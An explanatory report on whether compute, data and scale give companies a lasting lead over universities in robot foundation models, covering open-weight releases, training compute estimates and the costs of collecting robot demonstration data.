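# Open and proprietary models in robotics: do compute, data and scale concentrate advantage in companies?

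## What robot foundation models are, and what "open" means for them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls robots. Developers first train it on varied data, often from many kinds of robot, and then adapt it to particular machines and jobs. Engineers have traditionally written or trained a separate controller for each job. The name "foundation model" comes from an analogy with language models. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that makes robot foundation models, argues that broad training is why general language models came to beat specialised language software at the tasks that software was built for, and it expects the same to happen with robots.

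Anyone can download some robot foundation models, but others run only inside the companies that trained them or on those companies' servers. Making one takes computers, robots and many hours of recorded work, and a well-funded company can buy more of all three than a university laboratory can. Researchers disagree about whether that gives companies a lead that universities cannot close. The disagreement is hard to follow, partly because people in the field use "open" to mean different things.

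### From a pretrained network to a folded shirt

A two-armed robot might be given a crumpled T-shirt and the typed instruction "fold the shirt". Its policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next movements, and in a robot foundation model that program is a neural network. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a function that takes the camera images, the instruction and, optionally, the current joint positions, and outputs an action. With seven joints and a gripper on each arm, one action is a list of 16 numbers. Most recent policies output a run of actions at once, typically the next 50, or 800 numbers, because a large network is too slow to compute every small movement separately and a single run produces smoother motion.

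Developers rarely train this network from scratch. They usually start from a backbone, which is a language, vision or video network already trained, most often on images and text from the internet. It can tell a sleeve from a collar and match the word "fold" to pictures of folding. But it has never controlled a robot, and Sa and colleagues point out that it cannot predict contact forces or how a material will deform, which is much of what makes a shirt difficult to fold. A robot foundation model that starts from an image-and-text backbone and outputs robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

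The simplest way to get movements out of a language network is to treat them as words. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, output a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" for each camera image. The journalist Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that three of those numbers set the gripper's position, three its rotation and the last how far it opens. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how a mostly academic team did the conversion for its own VLA. For each dimension of movement, the team divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of its data into 256 equal steps, then replaced the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary of Llama 2, Meta's language model, with those steps. Ignoring the extremes kept a few extreme movements from making every step coarser.

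Many newer models attach a smaller network, an action head, that outputs exact numbers. Physical Intelligence trains the action head of its π0 model by flow matching. During training, the computer mixes the correct sequence of actions *A* with random noise *x* in the proportions (1 − *t*)*x* + *tA*, with *t* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *A* − *x*, the direction from the noise to the correct actions. When the robot faces the shirt, the policy starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction until it has a usable movement.

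Other developers start from a video network. A world action model predicts future video and robot actions together. For example, it predicts how the shirt will look over the next moments and the arm movements that get it there. The names are not settled. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, the robotics researcher Reuss (2025) counts policies with a video backbone as VLAs but excludes any policy without internet-scale pretraining. A survey that Reuss quotes requires only that the model take images and language as input. Some developers do not start from an existing network. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model that the start-up trained from scratch on recordings from devices people wore during ordinary activities.

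The model is then trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task together with the movements that did it. They are usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. An operator might fold a few hundred shirts with the robot's arms while its cameras and joint sensors record. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the operator's actions. In the simplest version, it minimises the average of ‖π(*o*, ℓ) − *a*‖², where *o* is the image, ℓ the instruction, *a* the operator's action and π the policy. Small errors add up under this method. If the gripper closes a centimetre wide of the hem, it leaves the shirt in a shape that no operator recorded, and the next prediction is worse. Predicting longer runs of actions at once helps, because the policy then makes fewer separate predictions.

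Developers train on demonstrations in two rounds. The first, pretraining, uses a large dataset covering many tasks and many embodiments. An embodiment is a robot's particular body, with its arms, hands, cameras and controls. This data may include drawers, cups and boxes but no shirts. The second round, fine-tuning, is shorter and uses data from the specific robot and task, so this is usually where the shirt recordings come in. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 to a variety of tasks. It is hard to do without some local data. *A1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only on public data often did much worse on the team's own robots, whose hardware, control interfaces and surroundings differed from those in the public data. The team, from two universities and a company, added 15,951 recordings of its own to the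 pretraining data for its model.

A zero-shot test measures how a model performs on tasks, objects or places for which it had no further training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot new to the model folded laundry, although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. The distinction between zero-shot use and fine-tuning is becoming less clear. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learns a simple, short task from a single example, with no change to its parameters.

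Robot datasets are commonly compared by data hours, or hours of recorded manipulation. The compute used in a training run is measured by its total number of FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

### The layers of openness

The makers of a shirt-folding model can publish or withhold its weights, training code and data separately. People ask first for the weights, the trained parameters, which let a laboratory run the model and fine-tune it on its own shirts. The training code lets others repeat or change the training procedure. The data lets them retrain the model from scratch, or check whether it was trained on shirt folding before being tested on it.

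The training recipe covers which data to mix, in what proportions and for how long, and nobody can read these choices off the weights. The OpenVLA developers found that they had to pass through their dataset 27 times, while language models typically make one or two passes. They also got better results by dropping one difficult dataset for the last third of training. Companies value this knowledge. Physical Intelligence considers the recipe, not the architecture, the decisive factor in π0.7, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

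Openness also depends on the licence, which sets what a user may do with a download. The backbone's maker can also set terms. *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, a converted copy of π0's weights, comes with both the permissive Apache licence and the terms of use for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. The last layer is the robot, since weights tuned to an arm that a laboratory cannot buy or build are of little use to it. Physical Intelligence released versions of π0 for ALOHA and DROID, two robot platforms that many laboratories already have.

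An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if its training code and data are private. A fully open model also has public training code and data. A closed model has private weights, and outsiders can use it only as partners or through an online service, if at all. The literature does not use these distinctions consistently. Reuss groups π0.5, Physical Intelligence's April 2025 model, with closed models because its training data is private, although its weights are public. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists "weights" as what RT-2 "ships". This means that RT-2 is a trained network rather than written code, but Google kept those weights private.

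Four cases cover most of the range:

| | OpenVLA | π0.5 | Physical Intelligence's online service | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Private | Private |
| Training code | Public | Public for fine-tuning | Private | Private |
| Robot data | Public | Mostly private | Private, apart from what the customer uploads | Private |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Anyone who accepts the licence | Customers from a waitlist | Selected partners |

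OpenVLA comes close to fully open, but its backbone does not, as its developers acknowledge in a footnote. The backbone combines Llama 2 with two image networks, and the makers of all three published the weights but neither the training data nor the code. Outsiders can therefore reproduce OpenVLA's robot training but not the backbone it starts from. Company models also depend on public backbones; π0.7, for example, is built on Google's Gemma 3. A university and a start-up may thus begin from much the same backbone and differ in the robot data and training recipe they add. Even on the robot side, a claim of full openness may not be fully met. Zhang and colleagues call A1 fully open and include data in the summary of what they release, but their detailed list covers only the scripts and manifests for processing it, so it is unclear whether they released their own recordings.

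The gap is wider for π0.5. Physical Intelligence pretrained the base model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then published the weights and the code for fine-tuning them. A copy of the model's documentation, *pi05 base*, lists parts of the original system that the company never released, including subtask prediction, which breaks a long job into steps. A laboratory can fine-tune the public version to fold shirts, and may do it very well, but it cannot reproduce the original training or rebuild the whole system.

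The online service goes further in that direction. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced it in October. Customers upload their demonstrations, the company fine-tunes a model on its own computers, and the robot exchanges images and actions with that model over the internet. After four days of using the service, the robot maker Almond had an arm smoothing the edges of machined parts. Some customers had trouble with their network connections. Customers get a more capable model than the public ones and have no infrastructure to run, but they cannot inspect the model, and the company can replace it. The service may suit a business that wants shirts folded, but it is a poor fit for a researcher who wants to know why the model fails.

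GEN-1 was available only to early partners when Generalist announced it in April 2026, and the company has since started a waitlist for its successor, GEN-1.5. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row after about an hour of robot data for the task. Outsiders can watch the video, but they cannot repeat the experiment because they don't have the weights or the data.

### How the field got here

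Google's RT-1 began this line of models in December 2022. Gopalakrishnan and Rao (2022), in *RT-1*, describe 17 months of teleoperation with 13 robots, and Google published the code. RT-2 followed in July 2023 and stayed closed. Lee dates the current robotics boom from RT-2, and five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence. Many laboratories, including Google's, pooled their recordings in a shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, and two open models trained on it, Octo and OpenVLA, appeared in 2024. Companies then began to release models themselves. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024, published its weights and code in February 2025 and later did the same for π0.5. The chip maker NVIDIA released GR00T N1 for humanoid robots in 2025. The reference list of *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) includes further releases from Xiaomi and from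 the robot maker Galaxea, which also released a dataset. Generalist's models and the newest ones from Physical Intelligence went to partners and customers instead.

### Universities, releasing companies and closed companies

Arguments about openness often conflate three groups: universities, which publish most of what they make; companies such as NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence, which have released the weights of at least some models; and companies such as Generalist, which keep theirs private. Comparing open with closed models is therefore a poor way to compare universities with companies, since π0.5 is an open-weight model that a company trained on private data. The groups also overlap. OpenVLA's developers came from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, but also from Toyota Research Institute, Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, and Physical Intelligence now releases some models and withholds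 others.

On one reading of the evidence, the companies' lead is real and will last. Reuss, who builds open models, observes that they match or beat company models on simulated benchmarks but fall well behind in zero-shot tests on real robots. Reuss attributes this gap to the companies' better data, better knowledge of what good data looks like, and enough staff and robots to run large trials. These advantages could all compound, since a company with more robots at work can record more data and run more tests.

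The other reading is that nobody yet has enough data, and that any apparent lead is small compared with the shortage everyone shares. *OpenVLA* put the largest robot datasets of 2024 at between 100,000 and a million examples, compared with the trillions of tokens probably used to train its backbone. Reuss thought in 2025 that most VLAs still struggled with unfamiliar or complex tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not master every task the company has tried.

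Both readings can be partly right, because a company may well be ahead in a field where everyone is short of data, but they lead to different predictions. If the lead is lasting, robots should keep improving as private datasets grow, and open models should fall further behind. If the shortage matters more, a cheap substitute for robot demonstrations that anyone can collect, such as video of people folding shirts, could erase much of the lead within a few years.

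## How much compute robot models need compared with language models

Few universities can train a large language model, because the computing alone costs far more than a research grant covers. Robot foundation models have so far needed much less compute, so compute alone probably doesn't explain the companies' lead in robotics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated that as of August 2025 the largest robot manipulation models typically took about 1% of the compute of the largest AI models in other fields.

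### The hundredfold gap

Epoch AI's fitted trends put the training compute of frontier AI models, most of them language models, at about 100 times that of leading robot models on 6 August 2025. Epoch AI collected robot models from published lists, its own database and the suggestions of two experts. It kept the 26 that their developers had tested on a real manipulation task and whose training compute it could estimate. It then fitted an exponential trend to the 14 that ranked among the five largest robot models when they appeared, and another to frontier AI models since 2018. Compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year on the robot trend and about 5 on the frontier trend, so the gap has widened slowly, from roughly 45 times at the start of 2018.

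The figure of 100 is approximate. In August 2025, the 90% confidence interval around the robot line spans a factor of about 20, which puts the gap between roughly 20 and 400 times. The line also runs above every 2025 robot model in the dataset. Two Google systems from 2022, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, pull it up because they used PaLM, a very large language model, to plan the robot's steps. Epoch AI calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier. The well-known robot models are individually much further below the frontier than the line. The table compares some of them with xAI's Grok 4, a language model and the largest model in the comparison.

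| Model | Released | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used how many times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | July 2023 | Google DeepMind | 5.7 × 10²³ | 880 |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | Stanford, Berkeley and others | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4,500 |
| π0 | October 2024 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² | 8,200 |
| Helix | February 2025 | Figure AI | 8.8 × 10²² | 5,700 |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10²³ | 860 |
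| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenVLA, built by a mostly academic team, took more compute than π0 or Helix, the model from the humanoid-robot company Figure AI. None of the three was large enough to be among the 14 leading models. Their order is uncertain because OpenVLA's figure is less than twice π0's, and the estimates may be well off. Epoch AI dropped models whose compute it could not estimate to within a factor of about 30, but the estimates it kept could still have large errors. It is safer to conclude that university teams were using compute in the same range as these companies in 2024. RDT-1B, a Tsinghua University model that appeared three weeks before π0, took about two-thirds as much compute as π0.

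### Most of the compute comes with the backbone

These totals include compute that the robot developers did not use themselves. Epoch AI counts all the compute anyone has used to train the parameters that affect a robot's actions. The total for RT-2 therefore includes the compute used to train its backbone, PaLI-X, and the separate image and language networks from which Google had built PaLI-X. The robot-specific part is much smaller. Among ten of the 26 models, GR00T N1.5 used the most robot-specific training compute, about 10²³ FLOP. That is around a sixth of the model's total, even after NVIDIA had enlarged the training set with synthetic and simulated data.

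The published figures allow a similar split for OpenVLA. According to *OpenVLA*, the final training run occupied 64 A100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, for 14 days:

64 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours ≈ 21,500 GPU-hours

An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 21,500 GPU-hours come to no more than 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the remaining compute went into training Llama 2, the language model in OpenVLA's backbone. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text, two to make a prediction and four to calculate the correction. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Together, the two parts make up the 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the table, and Meta's share is nearly four-fifths.

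OpenVLA's total compute is probably higher than π0's mainly because its developers chose a larger backbone, with 7 billion parameters against 3 billion. They did not have to supply the extra compute themselves, because Meta had already used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train Llama 2, which any laboratory can download and build on. Companies also build on published backbones, so inherited compute gives them no advantage over universities as long as somebody keeps publishing good ones.

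The backbones are also small. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes a robot model that outsiders can retrain from public data and code, reports that most have 2 to 4 billion parameters and the largest have 7 billion. The Substack writer ameliakmichael argues that backbones well behind the frontier can already handle the language tasks robots need, such as parsing commands, so progress in robotics depends only weakly on progress in frontier models. If so, a company gains little in robotics from owning a much better language model.

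*OpenVLA* compares its model with Google's RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters and took more than five times as much compute in total. OpenVLA's overall success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks, which the paper attributes to more robot data, cleaner data and a better image network. RT-2-X did better on tasks involving objects and concepts that appear on the internet but not in the robot data. The researchers expected this because RT-2-X had seen more internet data in pretraining and had kept training on it alongside the robot data. A large backbone therefore seems to help a robot with unfamiliar things, but here it did not make up for weaker robot data.

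### What a training run costs

OpenVLA's final training run took 21,500 A100 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $32,000, which a funded laboratory could afford. The 64 GPUs used for that run would need about 800 years, even at their top speed, to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

A much smaller model can need even less compute. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) set out to build a VLA that fits on one GPU. Most of the core team worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. To save compute, they kept the model to 450 million parameters, used only the first 16 layers of its language network and turned each camera image into just 64 tokens. They also left the backbone unchanged and trained only the action head, which has about 100 million parameters. They pretrained on 481 public datasets that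 individual users and laboratories had recorded on inexpensive robots. These datasets hold 10.6 million video frames, or about 100 hours at 30 frames a second, a hundredth of what Physical Intelligence used for π0. The team pretrained on four GPUs to handle large batches, though one would have been enough.

SmolVLA did well against π0 in its developers' own tests. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, it succeeded in 87.3% of attempts and π0 in 86.0%. On a real low-cost arm, after training on 50 demonstrations per task, SmolVLA averaged 78.3% success over three tasks, compared with 61.7% for π0. SmolVLA was better at stacking and sorting, but π0 was better at putting a cube in a box. Shukor and colleagues also report that SmolVLA trained about 40% faster and used a sixth of the memory.

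The public recordings came from the same class of inexpensive arms that the team tested on, which favours SmolVLA. Its success rate also fell from 90% to 50% when the team moved a Lego brick to positions absent from the demonstrations. The results are therefore good evidence that a small compute budget can produce a useful policy for short tabletop tasks with local demonstrations, but weak evidence about unfamiliar settings, where the companies claim their lead.

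The price of a final run also excludes the compute used earlier in the project. Shukor and colleagues put the whole SmolVLA project at about 30,000 GPU-hours, which is more than OpenVLA's final run, although the two may have used different kinds of GPU. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at three companies that build language models, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, where final training runs made up a minority of each company's research compute.

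### Adapting a model and running it

Most laboratories download a pretrained model, fine-tune it and run it, which takes far less compute than pretraining one. *OpenVLA* reports that fine-tuning all of the model's parameters for a new task took eight A100s between 5 and 15 hours, or $60 to $180 at the price assumed above. The paper also tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the layer applies *W* + *BA*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of width 32 has 262,144 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. With LoRA, only 1.4% of the parameters had to be trained, and one A100 finished the job in 10 to 15 hours.

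The success rate was similar with LoRA (68.2%) and full fine-tuning (69.7%). With only 33 trials per method and a margin of error of about seven points each way, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. LoRA used 59.7 GB of memory in that experiment, far more than the 24 GB on the RTX 4090, a top gaming card. A laboratory with only gaming cards would have to use smaller batches or a smaller model.

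Running OpenVLA is easier. It takes 15 GB of memory and makes about six predictions a second on an RTX 4090. *OpenVLA* reports that storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the memory to 7 GB with no loss of success on the robot. Storing the weights in 8 bits slowed the model to 1.2 predictions a second on the GPU used for the tests. The arm's controller was set for five a second, so the arm moved differently than it had in the training data, and success fell from 71.3% to 58.1%.

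Newer models avoid much of this problem by predicting longer runs of movements. Intel measured 0.294 seconds per prediction for the original π0.5 on one of its Core Ultra processors, about the same as on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots. If each prediction covers 50 movements and the robot makes 50 a second, a batch lasts one second, and the robot must request the next batch before it runs out. Shukor and colleagues derive that the request must go out while at least a fraction (*ℓ*/Δ*t*)/*n* of the batch remains, where *ℓ* is the time per prediction, Δ*t* the time per movement and *n* the number of movements in a batch. In this example the fraction is (0.294/0.02)/50, or about 0.29, so the robot never pauses if it sends a new image with 15 movements left.

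Model size is a weak predictor of speed. Le Fil Robotique's *VLA-HWBench* (2026) summarises tests of 18 open models on two on-board computers. On the NVIDIA machine, the slowest model took 82 times as long per prediction as the fastest, but the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation. The way a model generates its actions mattered more.

Developers can also shrink a model after training. In December 2026 Multiverse Computing, which compresses AI models, released Ash, a pair of models made by shrinking π0.5 by about 60%. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) says both ran on an on-board computer where the original ran out of memory. An AI-written commentary, Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), identifies the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 GB of memory and reports that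 the Ash models took up about 2.9 GB and made roughly four predictions a second.

Multiverse also reported higher benchmark scores than the original model, but the gains came mostly from extra training. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, a version compressed and then retrained to recover lost accuracy scored 53.9%, against 53.7% for the original. Further training on variations of the tasks raised the score to 58.1%. Multiverse ran all of these tests itself, in simulation, so nobody yet knows whether the compressed models work as well on a physical robot.

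### What a university laboratory can afford

University laboratories' access to GPUs ranges from one gaming card to time on a national supercomputer. The table uses a server with eight A100s to represent a reasonably well-equipped group. It shows how long that server would take to run the jobs described above, assuming that the SmolVLA team's GPUs were about as fast as A100s.

| Job | GPU-hours | Time on one eight-GPU server |
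|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning OpenVLA with LoRA | 10–15 | 10–15 hours, using one of the eight GPUs |
| Fine-tuning all of OpenVLA | 40–120 | 5–15 hours |
| OpenVLA's final training run | 21,500 | 112 days |
| The whole SmolVLA project | 30,000 | 156 days |

Almost any laboratory that owns such a server can fine-tune a model, and could do so many times in a month. Repeating OpenVLA's final training run would occupy the whole server for nearly four months, and few groups would accept making other students wait that long for one experiment.

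The OpenVLA developers did not rely on a server like this. They thank Toyota Research Institute for "significant funding and compute resources", and a Stanford research centre for more. OpenVLA, which took more compute than π0 or Helix, was therefore partly funded by a company, although universities led the work.

*OpenVLA* also lists three questions that its developers lacked the compute to answer: how the size of the backbone affects the policy, whether training on internet data alongside robot data helps, and which visual features work best. To save time and money, the team tested its design choices on a smaller dataset. It found, for example, that higher-resolution images tripled the training time without improving the robot's performance. Universities are at their greatest disadvantage in experiments like these, which produce the training recipe. A university may be able to pay for one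 large run, but a company can pay for the many trial runs that show which large run is worth doing.

### Is compute the bottleneck?

Epoch AI concludes that compute is not holding back robot manipulation. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train frontier models and could put far more compute into a robot model if it helped. Since they have not, Epoch AI infers that more compute would bring little at present, probably because robot data is scarce and perhaps also because of hardware. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. If the data shortage eased, those laboratories could scale up quickly, and robots might improve faster than their past progress suggests.

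This reasoning fits Google DeepMind, which released RT-2 in 2023 and had far more compute than the model required. It is less convincing for start-ups, which have no idle frontier-sized clusters, and it does not apply to universities. The estimates behind it also leave out compute spent on simulations and on generating training data. NVIDIA, for instance, trained GR00T N1 partly on data from its Cosmos video models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GR00T N1's own total is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so including the largest Cosmos model would raise it more than twentyfold.

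The omission matters more now than it did in 2025. A later Epoch AI report on robots describes developers who use compute to get around the shortage of demonstrations. Skild AI pretrains its models in simulation at massive scale, with many robot bodies, and 1X starts from a video-generating model. A company taking either approach could be limited by compute even though the final training of its policy takes little of it.

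The comparison also leaves out robot models whose compute outsiders could not estimate, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs than those it listed. The 1% figure therefore describes 2025 and does not cover the models that Physical Intelligence and Generalist announced in 2026.

The frontier compute figure in the ratio is also uncertain, since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for training. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement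 learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Another user replies that because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic's figures imply a smaller gap, but still a large one. GR00T N1.5 took about 170 times less compute than a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 860 times less than Grok 4. The figures do not directly correct the August 2025 calculation, because they concern later models and the frontier line at that date rested mainly on models from xAI and OpenAI. But they make FLOP a poorer measure of who is ahead. At its earlier pace, the frontier line would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP during 2026, yet Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement, according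 to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A robot company could likewise have a large lead in methods that estimates of its compute would not show.

Compute would matter more if the data shortage eased, because the compute needed for training grows with the number of examples times the number of passes through them. Suppose a university team obtained 100 times as much data as OpenVLA had and trained the same model in the same way. The run would take 2.15 million GPU-hours, or about $3.2 million at the assumed price, and OpenVLA's 64 GPUs would need almost four years. OpenVLA needed 27 passes through its data, but with so many more examples a single pass might be enough, which would reduce the run to about 80,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000. However, Generalist found with its GEN-0 model that small networks stop benefiting from more data sooner than large ones do, so the team might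 also need a bigger model.

Either bill would be small for a language-model company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese language-model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are already competing with Google DeepMind to build models for humanoid robots. Such companies could pay for the larger run as soon as they had the data, whereas a university team with the same data would first have to borrow the GPUs.

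## How robot data is collected, and why everyone is short of it

Epoch AI attributed the small training runs in robotics mainly to a shortage of robot data. Language-model developers had an easier start because people had already written the text they needed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text from the internet, and *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Nobody has a comparable stock of robot data. Developers have to pay people to make it, so a rich company could have a larger advantage in data than in compute.

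### Why there is no internet of robot actions

A developer can turn any paragraph of text into many training examples for a language model by cutting it at different points and having the model predict what comes next. A training example for a robot pairs what its cameras and joint sensors recorded at one moment with the movement it made next. The internet has plenty of videos of people folding shirts, but they don't record joint angles or finger pressure, and nobody can recover these exactly afterwards. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) add in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* that even a perfect copy of the hand's movements would give a robot the shape of a grip but not its firmness.

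Instruments therefore have to record these things during the task. A person can steer a robot through the task or do it themselves while wearing or holding a recording device, or a robot already in use can record its own work.

### Teleoperation

The operator wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a set of controls, and the robot copies the movement. After each take the operator crumples the shirt and starts again, and a reviewer later discards the bad takes. Potter says the main benefit is that the recording comes from the robot that will use it, so it closely matches what that robot can do.

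The equipment is expensive. Sensei, a start-up that wants to replace teleoperation, says in its Y Combinator profile that a teleoperation platform often costs $40,000 or more. Cameras, a work table and safety barriers add between $2,500 and $15,500, based on price ranges in Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a vendor's guide. Humanoid robots retail from about $19,000 to more than $100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026). The Chinese robot maker Leju sold 577 of its Kuavo humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan (about $46,000 at 20 yuan to $3, the rate used for every conversion below). Buyers who wanted the robots for data collection accounted for about 45% of the model's revenue.

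Operators' wages add to the cost. The Robotics Center guide puts them at $20 to $35 an hour in mid-cost American cities, plus 30–40% for benefits and taxes. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was offering up to $48 an hour for people to wear motion-capture suits and headsets, and wanted applicants between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11 who could walk for more than seven hours a day.

One operator cannot drive several robots at once. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker with a large data factory, assigns at least one collector to each robot, and on some tasks a second person resets the scene. Operators also spend much of the working day without producing usable data. Lee and colleagues needed two people per robot and got about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour.

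AgiBot's output per worker was much lower. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, an independent analyst's estimate from July 2026, derives it from the company's disclosures and from press visits. AgiBot published a dataset of 1,001,552 recordings with a total length of 2,976 hours, so the average recording lasts 10.7 seconds. A reporter watched one station make about 200 recordings in a day:

200 × 10.7 seconds ≈ 36 minutes

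Over roughly its first nine months, the factory averaged 11 hours of data a day in total, or less than seven minutes a day for each of its about 100 robots. The analyst blames time spent rebuilding scenes, breakdowns, staff gaps and robots waiting between tasks.

At the busy station's rate, one usable hour of data takes 13 to 16 hours of a collector's time, which costs 265 to 416 yuan in Chinese wages. The robot adds 473 yuan if it lasts three years, bringing the total to 740 to 890 yuan ($110 to $130). At the factory's average rate, the total is 3,990 to 4,800 yuan ($600 to $720). Such data sells in China for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so some factories probably lose money on it. The higher estimate assumes AgiBot disclosed all its recordings, and the true cost is lower if it kept some private.

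In China, governments pay part of the cost. The buyers named in Leju's stock-market filing are municipal development companies and a state research institute. More than 70 training grounds were open in the country by the end of June (TechNode, *China has more than 70 operational embodied-AI training grounds, report says*, 2026). So companies are not the only organisations that can pay for robots on this scale, though few universities could.

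The data also has defects. According to an opinion article in The Robot Report, operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. The model can also pick up an operator's personal habits. In TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews with data collectors, one in Beijing described sometimes closing the gripper on nothing without thinking. The trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. Repetitive work also limits the variety of the data. One worker profiled in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) can spend eight hours pouring the same cup of coffee.

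Better controls help people collect much more robot data. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways of recording demonstrations for robot hands, with ten people, five tasks and the same time limit for each. People made 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly by hand, compared with 151 and 28 using two existing systems. With the slowest system, nobody managed to erase a whiteboard or type on a keyboard. A laboratory with a good interface could therefore collect many times more data than one with a poor interface, for the same wages.

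### Handheld grippers, wearables and cameras

A cheaper method records a person doing the task without the robot. The collector holds a gripper like the robot's in each hand, and sensors track the grippers' path. Recording is much faster this way because the person feels the object and moves naturally. In *HuMI* (2026), which covers whole-body tasks for humanoids, experienced users recorded themselves drawing a sword from its sheath. In 15 minutes, they made 60 valid demonstrations with a wearable system and 18 by teleoperation.

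Even so, much of the working day yields no usable data. A 22-year-old in Shanxi province told TMTPost about a month spent folding clothes, sweeping and washing dishes with a headset, a battery backpack and two grippers. An eight-hour shift paid 120 yuan ($18) and had to produce at least three usable hours of data. At that minimum, the pay was 40 yuan per usable hour, less than a sixth of the wage cost at AgiBot's busy station. The grippers were awkward and often dropped thin clothes, so folding one garment could take more than ten attempts. Another collector gave up the grippers after less than three weeks because of the physical strain. The head of a collection company in Jiangsu lost several hundred hours of data because of one wrong setting.

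Companies can also record people's bare hands with a camera. Lee and colleagues got 45 minutes of usable footage per person-hour this way, about three times as much as by teleoperation. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators needed 2.6 times as long by teleoperation to record the same number of successful demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, and about five times as long for folding clothes. A woman in China is paid 20 yuan an hour to film herself doing chores, Scroll.in reports. In New York, the start-up Shift offered free apartment cleaning so it could sell recordings from cameras in its cleaners' caps, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

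Training data can be expensive even when the footage is cheap to record. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* said an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The total of $90 to $120 is close to the cost of an hour of teleoperation at a busy station.

A human hand also moves differently from a robot's. Lee and colleagues mapped recorded hand movements onto a robot hand by matching joint angles and replayed them in a simulator. Only 23 of 66 attempts succeeded, even with the objects in exactly the same places as in the recordings. Researchers therefore still disagree about how well such footage can replace robot data.

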